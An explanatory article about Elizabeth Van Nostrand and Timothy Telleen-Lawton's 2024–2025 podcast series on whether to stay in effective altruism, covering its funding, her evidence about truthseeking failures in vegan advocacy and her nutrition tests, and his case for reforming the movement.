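# Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton's conversations on effective altruism

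## The speakers, the recordings and where they appeared

Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton's conversations are a short podcast series about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and put them into practice. Van Nostrand quit the movement around May 2024, while her friend Telleen-Lawton stayed. In October 2024 they released a 35-minute recording in which he tried to persuade her to rejoin and she tried to persuade him to leave. Three more episodes followed between January and April 2025.

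### Effective altruism and its neighbours

The philosopher Peter Singer, in *New podcast release Will MacAskill*, describes EA as a movement that asks how to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its members' answers range from charities for the global poor to farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI. People take part to very different degrees. One reader who commented on the first episode on Van Nostrand's blog called themselves an EA mainly because they liked the idea and gave mostly to charities that the evaluator GiveWell ranks highly. Others work full time at EA organisations. EA has no membership roll, so when Van Nostrand writes that she "formally" quit, she means that she announced it on Facebook.

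The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the closest thing the movement has to a central institution. It runs EA conferences, supports local and university groups, and operates the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Much of the funding comes from elsewhere, mainly from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

The rationalist community formed around a different site, LessWrong, and shares an interest in reasoning well. Oliver Habryka, a guest on the podcast's fourth episode, revived the site after it nearly died, according to the introduction to *Oliver Habryka interview good discourse needs leadership*. The two communities share many members. One LessWrong commenter, who said they had not cross-checked the survey answers, guessed that about a third of rationalists also identify as EAs and that perhaps a tenth of EAs are rationalists. The communities still have separate cultures, and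 Van Nostrand left effective altruism while remaining active among rationalists. When Telleen-Lawton posted the first episode on the EA Forum, he told readers to comment on LessWrong if they wanted to be sure she would see their comments.

Some of the vocabulary comes from the rationalist side. Epistemics are the habits and norms a person or group uses to form, check and correct beliefs. Truthseeking is Van Nostrand's word for constantly seeking contact with reality, even when the answer is unwelcome. A crux is a point of disagreement that, if settled, would change someone's conclusion. Integrity, on the recordings, roughly means honesty and living up to one's stated values, but speakers and readers use the word differently. Sarah Cheng, who had just become CEA's interim lead for the EA Forum, wrote in her reply to the first episode that she had unresolved feelings about what it means.

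Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known EA donor of his day and had promised to give most of his fortune away. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of defrauding its customers. The collapse matters to the podcast because it bears on EA's growth and its ethics. By Cheng's account, EA expanded most in 2022, when FTX money was available, and slowed dramatically afterwards, so a complaint about how EA recruits may describe the boom better than what came later. The collapse also forced a movement that judges actions by their results to ask whether that habit makes dishonesty easier to excuse. One commenter on Telleen-Lawton's *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?* (2024), the EA Forum post of the first episode, called ends-justify-the-means rationalisation "a particular risk for EAs". Another thought that until EA learns to put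 integrity ahead of impact, it is not ready for as much power as it held at Bankman-Fried's height.

### The two speakers

Van Nostrand writes the blog Aceso Under Glass. In an earlier podcast interview, *07*, the host, savsidorov, introduced her as a freelance researcher who had worked in software engineering. Her signature method is the epistemic spot check, which LessWrong's reference page, *Epistemic Spot Check*, credits her with inventing. Checking every claim in a book takes too long, so she investigates a few from the opening chapters and uses the results to decide whether the rest is worth reading. For *Epistemic Spot Check: The Fate of Rome*, her check of Kyle Harper's book, she also turned claims from the book into prediction market questions, and several people forecast her conclusions before she gave them.

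On the project's fundraising page, *Elizabeth and Timothy Podcast on values in Effective Altruism*, Van Nostrand says that she has received grants from EA organisations and done work for a variety of them. She told LessWrong readers that she also had savings and sources of income outside both EA and rationality. She said this was one reason she had pushed so hard, since few people had both deep knowledge of EA and the freedom to annoy people in it. A Lightspeed grant, which she did not count as EA money, had covered her work on EA up to May 2024.

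Telleen-Lawton has been in EA since 2013 and in the East Bay rationalist group since 2016. He first joined GiveWell in 2013 and spent four years there, as a research analyst and in operations. In 2018 he became executive director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and in 2021 he joined the AI company Anthropic as head of procurement. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) lists him among its many authors, but not among its core contributors.

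Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton were friends, and neither pretended to be a neutral interviewer. In a later LessWrong comment, Telleen-Lawton counted her among his five closest friends. She wrote that she had returned to criticising EA only because talking to him felt wholesome, whereas most discussions of the subject gave her a "battery acid feeling". Their friendship probably explains why the first recording exists, and it is also a reason to expect gentler questioning than a stranger would have given her.

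### From the 2023 posts to the podcast

The dispute began in 2023, when Van Nostrand published a series of posts about EA vegan advocacy, meaning efforts by people within EA to persuade others to stop eating animal products. The central post's title, *EA Vegan Advocacy is not truthseeking, and it's everyone's problem*, states its thesis. A more general essay, *Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow*, followed in 2024. By her own account, the series ran for more than a year and earned many compliments, but there was no concrete evidence of any change she cared about. She left EA around the time her grant-funded work on it ended.

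Two of Van Nostrand's 2023 pieces, *Truthseeking when your disagreements lie in moral philosophy* and *Love, Reverence, and Life*, are easy to confuse with the podcast. They are written dialogues on LessWrong, in which two people type replies to each other and publish the exchange as a post. Van Nostrand wrote both with a vegan who had commented on her writing, and Telleen-Lawton took no part in them. His conversations with her are podcast episodes, released as audio with a transcript, though some listeners also called the first one a "dialogue".

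Van Nostrand published that first episode on her blog on 19 October 2024. She also posted it on LessWrong, and it was on the EA Forum by 26 October. She described the premise as him trying to get her to rejoin effective altruism while she tried to get him to quit. Telleen-Lawton said they were trying to settle whether they should both be EAs or both not be. Neither persuaded the other to switch. Telleen-Lawton agreed that leaving had been right for her, and said he wanted to put more work into fixing effective altruism.

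The schedule then slipped. In an update on the fundraising page, Van Nostrand reported that they had recorded three episodes, planned to release one on 15 December and would probably discard the other two. The second episode, *Can we rescue Effective Altruism?*, came out in January 2025. In it, Telleen-Lawton explains what he still values in EA and presents the start of a plan to rescue it.

The third conversation, *Austin Chen on Winning, Risk-Taking, and FTX*, appeared on Van Nostrand's blog on 3 April 2025 and on the EA Forum six days later. Chen works at Manifund, a site where people raise money for charitable projects. He previously worked at the prediction-market company Manifold and helps run its conference, Manifest. He argued that Bankman-Fried should be "freed and put back to work", but neither host was convinced.

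The fourth episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), was released on 28 April and features Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. It is about Open Philanthropy and its main funder, Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Habryka claims that Moskovitz grew more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this narrowed what Open Philanthropy could fund. The "bandwidth" of the title is the contact between Open Philanthropy's staff and Good Ventures, which he says was too limited for the staff to argue for exceptions. A good project that posed little reputational risk could therefore still go unfunded, unless the low risk was obvious to someone who would never hear the case for it.

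The hosts acknowledged that the episode presents one side of a dispute. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end. Habryka had a stake in the dispute because Good Ventures had stopped supporting Lightcone. The only commenter on the EA Forum post, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, said they knew little of the background but suspected that Moskovitz had acted mainly on moral objections and less out of concern for reputation.

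A fifth episode was planned, but the published series appears to consist of four. The next update on the fundraising page lists four released episodes and a fifth that had been recorded but was awaiting feedback from the person interviewed. Van Nostrand planned to release it and then make another. Her final report, months later, lists no fifth release. In it, she only refers back to the earlier update and says she should have closed the project then.

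### How far to trust the transcripts

Van Nostrand trims the recordings for interest and time. Under the policy she published with the Chen episode, guests and hosts may also remove things they said, on the theory that this is no worse than never having said them. The hosts aim to flag serious cuts but do not guarantee it.

An automatic tool produced the initial transcript of the first episode. Van Nostrand went over it many times, but a LessWrong reader still found several lines with no speaker label and one, just under ten minutes in, that seemed to attribute her words to Telleen-Lawton. Telleen-Lawton thanked the reader and said they might not fix it, because corrections were painful to make, especially in the YouTube version. In a conversation about who believes what, a swapped label can reverse the meaning of a passage, so it is worth checking a surprising line against the audio before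 quoting it.

Telleen-Lawton imagined publishing each conversation at least twice, once nearly unedited with a transcript that readers could correct themselves, as on Wikipedia, and once as a short version with footnotes pointing to the full one. He would do this only if they had enough editing capacity, and at that point Van Nostrand was doing all the editing herself.

### Who paid, and what the speakers wanted

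The project raised $7,810 through Manifund. The rest of its money came from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to strengthen the EA community, and from patrons who support Van Nostrand's blog through the subscription site Patreon. An EA fund therefore helped pay for a series whose co-host had publicly given up on EA. This is slight evidence against the idea that the movement's funders would refuse to fund criticism, though by then the project also had a co-host who wanted to repair the movement.

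Van Nostrand preferred small donors to a grant because she thought they were much better evidence that people were listening to the podcast. Independence had little to do with her preference. A LessWrong reader had suggested that the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, should pay her for the value of her criticism and say publicly that it had. She liked the idea of being paid, but replied that the podcast was only worth making if people were listening. A grant shows that one committee approved, while forty unprompted donations of $20 show that forty people cared enough to pay. For the same reason, she said, donations made because Effective Ventures had told people to give would be more like a grant. The fundraising page states more generally that the number of donors predicts impact, whatever the size of their gifts.

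By that measure the result was modest. The Manifund page shows only six donations, averaging about $1,300, and Chen and Anton Makiievskyi each gave that amount. Chen also approved the project for Manifund and later appeared as a guest. The support seems to have come from a few people close to the subject rather than from many listeners, though the count excludes Van Nostrand's Patreon patrons. Once pledges had covered the five planned episodes, she told readers that small donations were no longer necessary but still meant something to her emotionally.

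Both hosts hoped to bring some clarity to truthseeking, integrity and what they called group intelligence within EA, but for different reasons. Telleen-Lawton wanted to use that clarity to help heal the movement. Van Nostrand had given up on healing it and was looking for like-minded people, wherever they might end up. The EA Forum title reflects this difference by pairing "renaissance", a revival of EA, with "diaspora", the scattering of its people into other projects. When Chen approved the funding, he hoped the hosts would bring in people who help to steer EA, and he named Cheng. She had offered to talk, but neither guest in the published episodes came from CEA.

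The fundraising page also lists ways the project could fail, such as people ignoring the information or the episodes generating "a lot of heat and no light". One early listener on Manifund liked Van Nostrand's posts but was disappointed by the first episode, without quite saying why. Van Nostrand guessed that the episode contained no new facts for people who had kept up with her writing, because it was mostly about the emotional journey, which she thought was the right choice for that episode. On the recording, Telleen-Lawton had predicted that listeners would complain about the lack of specific evidence, and she had answered that she had written hers down ahead of time.

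## Van Nostrand's evidence that effective altruism fails at truthseeking

Van Nostrand argues that nobody can pursue a goal sensibly without contact with reality, and that EA was giving up that contact on at least one subject by tolerating false and evasive claims about vegan nutrition. She left because she had said so at length and seen nothing change, and she no longer wanted to lend the movement her name. In *Why I quit effective altruism and why Timothy Telleen-Lawton is staying* (2024), her announcement of the first episode, she notes that the middle of this story draws heavily on her earlier posts. Those posts contain most of the evidence.

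### Contact with reality

The principle comes from *Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow*, which Van Nostrand published in May 2024 for readers in EA. She calls truthseeking the "meta principle" without which all consequentialist principles, those that judge actions by their results, are meaningless. She argues that someone who acts on a wrong picture of the world might as well be "pushing buttons at random". The picture also becomes less accurate unless people maintain it, and some people have reasons to distort it.

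Much of the essay is practical advice. Van Nostrand suggests that readers delegate opinions knowingly instead of absorbing them. They should choose whose judgement to use, on which topics and up to what stakes, and tell others that the opinion is borrowed. She recalls that a year after joining EA, she was angry to discover J-PAL, a research centre that studies anti-poverty programmes, because a second good source meant she had to think for herself again. She also recommends projects small enough to understand, because someone who has taken another person's word for why a problem matters most cannot tell which news should change the plan.

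Van Nostrand also says people owe it to each other to publish their failures, share unwelcome facts and cite only sources they would defend. CEA once told many rejected grant applicants that it was short of funds, although it had spent less than its own goal, and was then dismayed when fewer people applied the next time. Lying worries her less than bias that people pass on without noticing. She imagines a doctor who believes in his cancer drug and rounds down its side effects in his own mind. A deliberate liar would still know the true figures and might eventually be alarmed by them.

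Van Nostrand had meant to write "a grand post" defending the principle and says the result is mostly a set of pointers. One LessWrong reviewer replied that they still wanted the grand post. The missing argument matters because the essay makes a good case that every goal needs some contact with reality but never works out how much is enough, or when more accuracy stops being worth what people give up for it. Van Nostrand reports that many people agree with her in the abstract but choose differently when it requires a sacrifice. Cheng, the EA Forum's interim lead, said her team had featured the essay there before they knew about the podcast. So the principle is popular in EA, and the disagreement is about practice.

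### What the vegan advocacy post documents

Van Nostrand's main evidence about how effective altruism works in practice is *EA Vegan Advocacy is not truthseeking, and it's everyone's problem*, from September 2023. She argues that EA vegan advocates have spread falsehoods and punished people for looking into awkward questions. She doubts that the bad arguments persuade anyone, but thinks they make the subject so tiring that people drop it, and newcomers then hear the moral case for veganism without the practical difficulties. She attributes most of the problem to well-meaning people caught in a bad system and asks readers not to look for scapegoats.

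She describes seven patterns:

- Advocates discourage a question because they dislike where the answer might lead.
- They attack positions that the writer has explicitly disowned.
- They rely on vague claims and implications that nobody can pin down.
- They open with fierce disagreement that dissolves, after hours of replies, into near agreement.
- They cite poor sources, then switch to another poor source when someone finds the flaws.
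- They derail conversations about food on EA Facebook until people stop having them in public.
- They leave known falsehoods standing until these become a publicity problem.

The easiest of Van Nostrand's examples to follow is about switching sources. Karthik Sekar, a data scientist at a plant-based meat company, had argued that cats can and should be vegan. Van Nostrand checked what looked like his best source, a review of other studies. Only four of those studies, with a total of 39 subjects, used blood tests instead of owners' reports, and more than half of those subjects had eaten vegetarian food that was not vegan. Sekar conceded that the review did not make a strong or clear case, offered a different paper, and eventually fell back on an argument from biochemistry. Van Nostrand wrote that she would have respected that argument if he had started with it.

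Her first and most disputed example is Martín Soto, a commenter who had objected to her first nutrition tests. She asked him whether it was acceptable to share true information about vegan nutrition. From his long answer she concluded that he wanted to suppress public discussion of the problems, because harm to people who go vegan badly mattered less to him than harm to animals. She admired him for facing the trade-off but did not trust how he weighed it, because he cannot know how large the harm to people is if nobody may discuss it in public. She added that he thought "naive veganism", meaning going vegan without learning about nutrition, was "a made-up problem".

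Soto replied under the LessWrong version of the post that Van Nostrand had strongly misrepresented him, and asked her to remove the passages until they settled the matter. He said he had called the problem rare among the vegans he knew, not made up. He also said he wanted a broader discussion of nutrition that did not single out vegan diets, rather than silence, and thought private communication could bring problems to light. One reader checked his comments and sided with Van Nostrand, pointing to a passage in which Soto doubted that openly stating true facts would yet be "viable or generally beneficial for many topics" in that community. Another reader spot-checked the same section for LessWrong's annual review of its best posts and voted against the post at maximum strength because it "too-often mischaracterizes the views of the people it quotes".

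Van Nostrand's "made-up problem" line looks wrong, but Soto's own words give some support to the charge that he wanted to limit open discussion. Van Nostrand added a link to the dispute and stood by her summary. She also warned readers that Soto's replies continued the pattern she was describing, because a long thread of objections makes the subject even harder to discuss. If she has misread someone, then, their defense becomes further evidence against them. She saw part of this problem and wrote that authors should not judge challenges to their own work. She proposed a reader poll with a penalty for whoever lost, but knew of no way to run one fairly.

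A similar dispute arose over the Adventist Health Study-2, a large observational study of diet and health. Van Nostrand wrote that several people had cited it as if it were nearly a randomised trial in favour of veganism. A few days later she added a note saying that the noise in the study is larger than most of the differences between diets, and that her complaint was about people presenting it as strong evidence. Natália Mendonça, whose comment was among those Van Nostrand meant, replied that she had never compared the study to a randomised trial and had been careful to call its findings weak.

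Van Nostrand drew most of her examples from replies to her own posts and did not try to collect a representative sample because, she says, good comments elsewhere do not cancel out bad ones. That reasoning is fair for establishing that the patterns exist, but her examples don't show how common they are. The disputes over Soto and Mendonça are also a reason to read the original comments as well as her summaries.

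### The claim about health

The claim that drew this resistance was modest. In *Change my mind*, a 2023 post that preceded the one on advocacy, Van Nostrand argued that veganism involves trade-offs, that health is one of them, and that the health problems are often but not always solvable. She treated the ethics of animal suffering as a separate question. In the post's introduction, she complained that some EA advocates denied the trade-offs outright and that more implied there were none while saying things that were technically true. As a result, she wrote, "a generation of EAs" had gone vegan without researching their health, and some were already suffering health problems.

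She called the post her "Plan C". Plan A had been to offer information and practical help, and Plan B had been to ask objectors why they thought the help was harmful. Their objections made sense to her only if they believed that giving up animal products didn't make it harder to eat well, but nobody would defend that belief when she asked.

Her best figure for the size of the problem came from Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates. In the advocacy post, she first wrote that Faunalytics had found that about 20% of vegetarians and vegans quit for health reasons. A reader pointed out that the survey had asked former vegetarians and vegans whether they had experienced certain health problems while on the diet, not whether those problems had made them quit. Van Nostrand missed the point the first time, then thanked the reader for persisting and corrected the post. She replaced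 the claim with her own calculation that 20% develop health issues, which she said was sensitive to its assumptions. Another reader distrusted any such figure because poor health is a more flattering reason to give for quitting a diet than inconvenience.

### The nutrition tests

Van Nostrand also collected her own data. In 2022 she worked in Lightcone's co-working office, where many people had gone vegan for ethical reasons with little thought about nutrition. With grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, she arranged two rounds of nutritional tests there. She reported the first in *Vegan Nutrition Testing Project* (2023) and the second in *Lessons learned from offering in-office nutritional testing*.

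| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 6, plus one vegan who shared private blood results | 20, of whom 13 sent her their results |
| Who they were | 4 vegans or near-vegans, 1 vegetarian, 1 omnivore | People with fatigue first, then vegans, then vegetarians, then anyone in the office |
| What was measured | A broad urine panel with iron added, and one follow-up blood test | Blood levels of ferritin (a marker of stored iron), other iron markers, B12 and vitamin D |
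| Iron | 3 of the 4 vegans or near-vegans severely deficient | 2 people anaemic; about 5 of 8 low in ferritin |
| B12 | No deficiencies | No deficiencies |
| Vitamin D | Low-normal in both blood tests | 60% low, including 15% clinically deficient |

Neither round had a control group. In the second, the laboratory forgot to run the ferritin test for half the participants, so only eight people have a result. Some of the claims in the first report also go beyond its data. Van Nostrand wrote that only one of five near-vegans had solidly good ferritin, but she had blood results for just two of them.

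The second report is much more careful. She says the sample is too small and too skewed to compare vegans with anyone else, and that using it to estimate how common deficiencies are would be "an epistemic sin". On whether veganism was to blame, she writes: "I still think yes but you shouldn't change your opinion based on the results."

On the podcast she was less careful. She said she had to "test a lot of people" and had found "exactly what I thought I would": serious nutritional problems in enough people to cause concern, though not in everyone. Before the first round she had predicted shortages of iron, B12 and vitamin D. She was right about iron and partly right about vitamin D, but nobody in either round was short of B12, probably because so many were already taking supplements.

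One LessWrong reader asked how many people Van Nostrand had tested. When the reader learned that the second round had about 20, they objected that 6 people and then 20 could not support strong claims about the roughly 3,000 vegetarians and vegans in a movement of more than 7,000. Van Nostrand said that her posts had inspired others to get tested, at least doubling the total by her estimate, but those people were self-selected and she had no systematic results from them. The objection is right, although the size of the movement matters less than how the 20 were chosen and how many results are missing. A random sample of 20 would give some useful information about 3,000 people, but very little can be learned from 20 who were picked for being tired, when many of their results are missing.

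The tests do support a narrower worry, that some people in that office were neglecting health problems a cheap test could find. Nobody in the first round had planned to get tested, including people with obvious symptoms and people whose doctors had recommended it. Three months after the second round, neither of the two anaemic participants had started treatment. The tests cannot show that a vegan diet caused those problems, let alone that anyone's advocacy had hidden the risk.

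### The dialogues with Tristan Williams

Not every vegan reader fought her. One wrote that they had appreciated the whole series and called her discussion of the trade-offs "consistently fantastic". Another, Tristan Williams, became her partner in the two written dialogues of 2023, *Truthseeking when your disagreements lie in moral philosophy* and *Love, Reverence, and Life*. The two had already disagreed in an exchange under the advocacy post.

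Williams described a vegan in his university EA group who was offered macaroni cheese. The man worked out that eating it and giving the money he saved to an animal charity would do more good than refusing, but he refused anyway. Williams thought the man had a point, because any standard short of veganism is hard to keep, and people who break it tend to slip back gradually. Williams cared most about a loving relationship with animals that does not depend on calculations of benefit. He hoped people would one day regard eating animals as they regard child abuse, as something beyond debate.

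Van Nostrand answered that she thought she understood, because she felt the same way about truth. She said that respect for truth was more than a tactic, and that anyone who traded it away for a short-term gain would end up with "nothing but ashes". Each of them had something they would not trade away and could recognise that feeling in the other, but they differed over what it was. A norm that places eating animals beyond debate would also close off some of the questions she wanted people to ask, including what the downsides are for people who stop eating them.

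### Whether anything changed

Van Nostrand had asked vegan advocates to admit that veganism is a constraint, take responsibility for the nutritional education of people they convert, answer the arguments that others actually make, and correct false claims from their own side. Her larger aim was for people to use vegan advocacy as a worked example when diagnosing other problems in EA. She later wrote in a LessWrong comment that, as far as she knew, she was the only person who had tried, and that her attempt had had little visible effect.

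Lincoln Quirk, a board member of Effective Ventures, disagreed. He said that he read nearly everything Van Nostrand wrote and occasionally cited it to others in EA leadership, and that such effects take time to show. She would not credit influence she could not observe. Her writing did have small effects on individuals, though these fell short of the change she had hoped for in the movement's habits. One reader who had been a vegetarian in the Lightcone offices in 2022 got tested for iron deficiency because of her post and began taking supplements, though not for iron.

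### From one cause to a whole movement

Van Nostrand chose vegan advocacy as her case because its methods were crude enough to see clearly. The case reflects on EA generally because of how everyone else behaved. She says that she and many others had believed for years that advocates were spreading falsehoods, but kept quiet because arguing was a lot of work for no obvious benefit. She calls this a weak "epistemic immune system" and reasons that a movement that lets easily spotted falsehoods pass will miss subtle ones too.

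The same vegetarian reader from Lightcone thought the case was isolated. They had little contact with vegan advocates, found that most EAs they knew reasoned well, and had learned about the nutritional risks mainly from other EAs. Cheng argued that veganism is unusually hard to discuss honestly because it gets tied up in people's identities, and that this is much less true of most topics in EA. She agreed with much of the post but did not see it as strong evidence of a severe, broader problem. She also thought Van Nostrand was exaggerating when she said on the podcast that EA had missed "obvious lies that everyone knew".

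However, veganism is not a fringe interest in EA. A LessWrong commenter cited a 2019 survey in which 46% of EAs were vegetarian or vegan. One of Van Nostrand's examples also has little to do with diet. For years, Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, promoted leafleting based on numbers that critics had challenged. By her account, its staff privately admitted that the evaluation was flawed and intended to add a disclaimer, but disowned the figures only after a hostile article appeared in late 2016. This is her best evidence against an institution, since most of the other examples are comments by individuals. But it still concerns animal advocacy, and she told part of it from memory because she could not retrieve the original correction.

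To extend her argument, Van Nostrand needed equally detailed cases from other parts of EA, such as global health or AI safety. The advocacy post promised a "wider but shallower" review of them. Two months later she acknowledged that it had not appeared. She worried that she had broken something of a promise to vegan advocates, because she had presented her criticism of them as a first step towards criticising something larger. The nearest thing she published was the truthseeking essay, which contains at least 20 examples, good and bad, usually in less than a paragraph each. She warned that every reader would find at least one unfair. Cheng guessed that she had not meant the essay as evidence about EA.

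This limits Van Nostrand's answer on the recording, where she said she had already written down her evidence. One listener who knew the advocacy post asked where the rest of the evidence was, and another pointed to the links in the video's description. Cheng followed the two links and found the advocacy post and the truthseeking essay. The post is detailed but covers only animal advocacy. The essay covers a wide range of topics without developing any of its examples at length.

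The evidence a person needs before leaving EA depends partly on the standard they apply. Van Nostrand grants that EA is better at truthseeking than most comparable groups, but she objects that it falls far short of what it professes, and she did not want to vouch for it with her name. Someone who compares EA with the available alternatives could accept everything she documented and still decide to stay.

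## Telleen-Lawton's case for staying and reforming

Telleen-Lawton argues for staying in EA, though he wrote in *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?* that with Van Nostrand's experience he would also have left when she did. He thinks EA is ready for a "Renaissance", and he plans to challenge it to live up to his own standards of integrity. The two friends agreed that if he gives up on EA meeting that challenge, as she did, he should leave too.

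### Testing Hogwarts

They called this task checking "the integrity of Hogwarts", after the school of magic in the Harry Potter books. In their analogy, a true wizard has to test the school's integrity before graduating, because a student who takes the school at its word could become a villain. The test also applies to the student, since people can only be trusted if they respect their own moral compass. By this reasoning, habit or loyalty is not a good enough reason for a member to stay in EA.

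Telleen-Lawton's condition for leaving is vague, though. It has no deadline or standard for success, and it depends on when he gives up, so another person could watch the same events and decide differently. Van Nostrand thought she had once been in much the same state. For years she had concerns about EA that she could not put into words, until she found a case in vegan advocacy that was clear enough to document. On her account, he may be at an earlier stage of the same process.

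The first episode covers more of Van Nostrand's reasons than Telleen-Lawton's. Cheng noticed that he seldom questioned or challenged her. When Van Nostrand asked which EA leaders he most resonated with, he said they were friends, most of whom did not want to be talked about in public. He thought this was a bad sign for the movement's health.

He came closest to naming a test five days after posting the episode, in a comment on another EA Forum member's reflections about FTX. The member had written that people in EA should not beat themselves up for not knowing about the fraud. Telleen-Lawton disagreed, using the member's own comparison with priests. If a tenth of priests turned out to be preying on children, he wrote, the honest ones should make it a high priority to work out what changes to their church would reduce that number. Similarly, EA needed reason to be confident that the next billionaire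 it produced would not be another Bankman-Fried. He asked whether anyone would claim that FTX could not happen in today's EA, and offered to interview them on the podcast. He thought EA was not ready for another FTX but perhaps could be in a year. He did not say he would leave if EA made no progress by then.

### Reform or a lifeboat

Van Nostrand did not expect EA to change course. She thought it more likely that a few people would leave in a "lifeboat" and build a new version of the movement with higher standards of integrity. She argued that most institutions drift over time towards the habits of the culture around them, because those habits are easiest, and that this culture does not put good epistemics first. A group that wants to do better has to fight the drift constantly and with skill. She could not say whether EA was getting worse by 5% a year or 25%, but she thought it did not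 correct itself enough to stop the drift.

CEA's leadership agrees with Telleen-Lawton here. *CEA will continue to take a principles first approach to EA* argues for improving EA instead of abandoning it, partly because all rival communities of comparable impact have flaws too. That is a reasonable answer to someone choosing among existing groups, but Van Nostrand was talking about a group that did not exist yet.

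One commenter on *Why I quit effective altruism and why Timothy Telleen-Lawton is staying* thought Van Nostrand's criticism was having more effect than she believed. She asked whether they would bet money that within three to five years her work would have moved EA to something she could live with. They said they definitely would not, but they would bet that the lifeboat would work "at least a bit", partly because of her posts. So even a reader who defended criticising EA would not bet on the outcome Telleen-Lawton wants, and the bet they would make on the lifeboat required much less success.

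Nobody was sure what the lifeboat would be. A commenter from Manifund suggested AI safety, but admitted that the field is less cohesive than EA and in many ways not a direct successor. Van Nostrand said she would love that to be true, because she considers AI safety EA's most important topic, but she suspected it might also be what poisoned EA. People in global development seemed much more grounded to her.

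Another LessWrong reader proposed a way to start a new group. The founders would interview people who had become disillusioned with EA, list their common complaints, and look in organisational psychology and the history of successful groups for structures that prevent each one. They would put the best of these into a charter, which critics would try to find flaws in. The group would begin with a single problem, such as bad funding incentives or the difficulty of giving and receiving criticism, and expand only if that went well. The reader also advised against marketing it as a "replacement for EA", since the two didn't need to be adversaries. This plan would make the choice between reform and a lifeboat less stark, because EA could copy whatever worked.

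A new movement would still face some of EA's old problems. The Manifund commenter thought EA had declined partly because it never enforced a boundary between members and outsiders, whereas successful religions demanded sacrifices. Van Nostrand agreed that EA had damaged itself by welcoming nearly everyone. But she thought strict entry tests cut a movement off from useful work outside it, attract people who want validation, and put off thoughtful people who have other options.

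Both a reformed EA and a new community would also need people to uphold their standards. One reader, considering both options, doubted that people like themselves would ever be keen to expel anyone. Steady, mild criticism of bad arguments might work instead, but it takes a lot of time and emotional effort, and people who enjoy internet fights are often the wrong ones to do it. The reader concluded that good moderators probably have to be paid. If so, a new community would need money early on, and EA already has some.

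### Integrity before power

On the EA Forum, Ariel Simnegar offered a different reason to stay. Simnegar distinguished "cause-first" members, who belong to EA for what it achieves, from "member-first" ones, who care most about how its people treat each other. Simnegar was cause-first, and would call themselves an EA as long as the community broadly put its resources into the causes that do the most good, counting everyone impartially. Van Nostrand seemed to be member-first, which would explain why she gave so much weight to false claims about vegan diets.

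Simnegar agreed that advocates should be honest about the health trade-offs, but cared far more about sending money to the best interventions. Simnegar argued that, given how many animals live on farms, someone who weighed harms by their size should worry more about an anti-vegan campaigner on Facebook than about a vegan who wrongly denies any health trade-offs. Simnegar compared Van Nostrand's complaint to sounding an alarm because EA's advocates of kidney donation had not said enough about the risks to donors. In Simnegar's view, those advocates should say more, but the people who receive the kidneys matter too.

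One commenter answered that Van Nostrand was deciding whether to associate with EA, and nobody had asked her to associate with anti-vegan campaigners. The commenter argued that people have more reason to enforce honesty in their own movement, and a better chance of improving it. The commenter also thought that tolerating misleading claims because they spare animals had the "aroma" of ends-justify-the-means thinking, which EAs had learned to fear from FTX. Telleen-Lawton went further, saying Simnegar's comment seemed to suffer from the same logic.

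That was a little unfair to Simnegar, who had not defended false claims but had treated correcting them as a low priority. FTX is also a distant comparison, since its founder defrauded customers, while the advocates at worst misled people about nutrition. But both cases may involve a habit of excusing dishonesty by pointing to the good it does. Someone worried about that habit has a reason to object while the stakes are still small.

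Telleen-Lawton liked Simnegar's distinction but replaced it with one between putting "Alignment/Integrity" first and putting "Power/Impact" first. He did not define alignment, though he evidently meant something close to integrity. He wrote that alignment should be the top priority for basically every institution this century, and that an institution should put power first only to the extent that it believes it has solved alignment at that level of power. He thought Van Nostrand had the right priority, and that EA was not yet ready to regain the power it had when Bankman-Fried was at his peak.

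Under this rule, a movement must meet a higher standard as it grows, so EA could be trustworthy enough to run a modest charity fund but not to handle a billionaire's fortune. Telleen-Lawton could also support EA's continued existence while opposing its expansion. Similarly, another EA Forum commenter had considered quitting and had stopped organising an EA group because they were not confident about helping the movement grow, but they kept taking part for what they saw as its redeeming qualities.

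The rule's weak point is the word "believes". An institution that reasons badly about itself may wrongly believe that it has solved the problem, and EA's trust in Bankman-Fried is an obvious warning. The rule therefore needs an outside check, or at least members willing to do the testing that Telleen-Lawton has taken on.

Simnegar agreed that the disagreement was better described as integrity versus impact, but would not put either one first in every case. For example, they would rather the next $1 million went to EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund than to a new foundation for investigating and improving EA's epistemics. This is a fair way to choose between two grants, but it doesn't address much of the dispute. Van Nostrand had mainly asked advocates to admit trade-offs and correct falsehoods from their own side, and neither requires a foundation. A preference about the next million also doesn't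 settle how much power EA should have before it can be trusted with it.

Simnegar also rated EA's integrity much higher than Telleen-Lawton did, and suggested that the two might disagree about the facts, what integrity means, or how much to expect of a community. Telleen-Lawton's standard seems fairly modest. Elsewhere in the thread he said that he believed in minimum moral standards, like laws or a code of conduct, but not in "moral imperatives" that leave a person no choice. Simnegar had never heard a vegan advocate deny the trade-offs, but said that many more cases, enough to show deep problems in how the community reasons, could change their mind. Whether such cases exist is a crux of the disagreement, and Van Nostrand's published evidence, most of it about animal advocacy, does not settle it.

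### Whether growth is a reason to leave

The vegetarian reader from the Lightcone offices had a different argument for staying. They placed people on a range from weird to normal and thought weirder people were more willing to say difficult truths despite the social consequences. Early EA had a larger share of such people. The reader guessed that their number had not fallen since and their reasoning had not got worse, but many people who were more conventional had joined them. In the reader's view, this growth had diluted EA's good epistemics without destroying them. It also meant that more people were acting on good ideas, so the reader saw no reason to abandon the movement. Anyone who wanted sharper conversation could find a circle inside EA or go to LessWrong.

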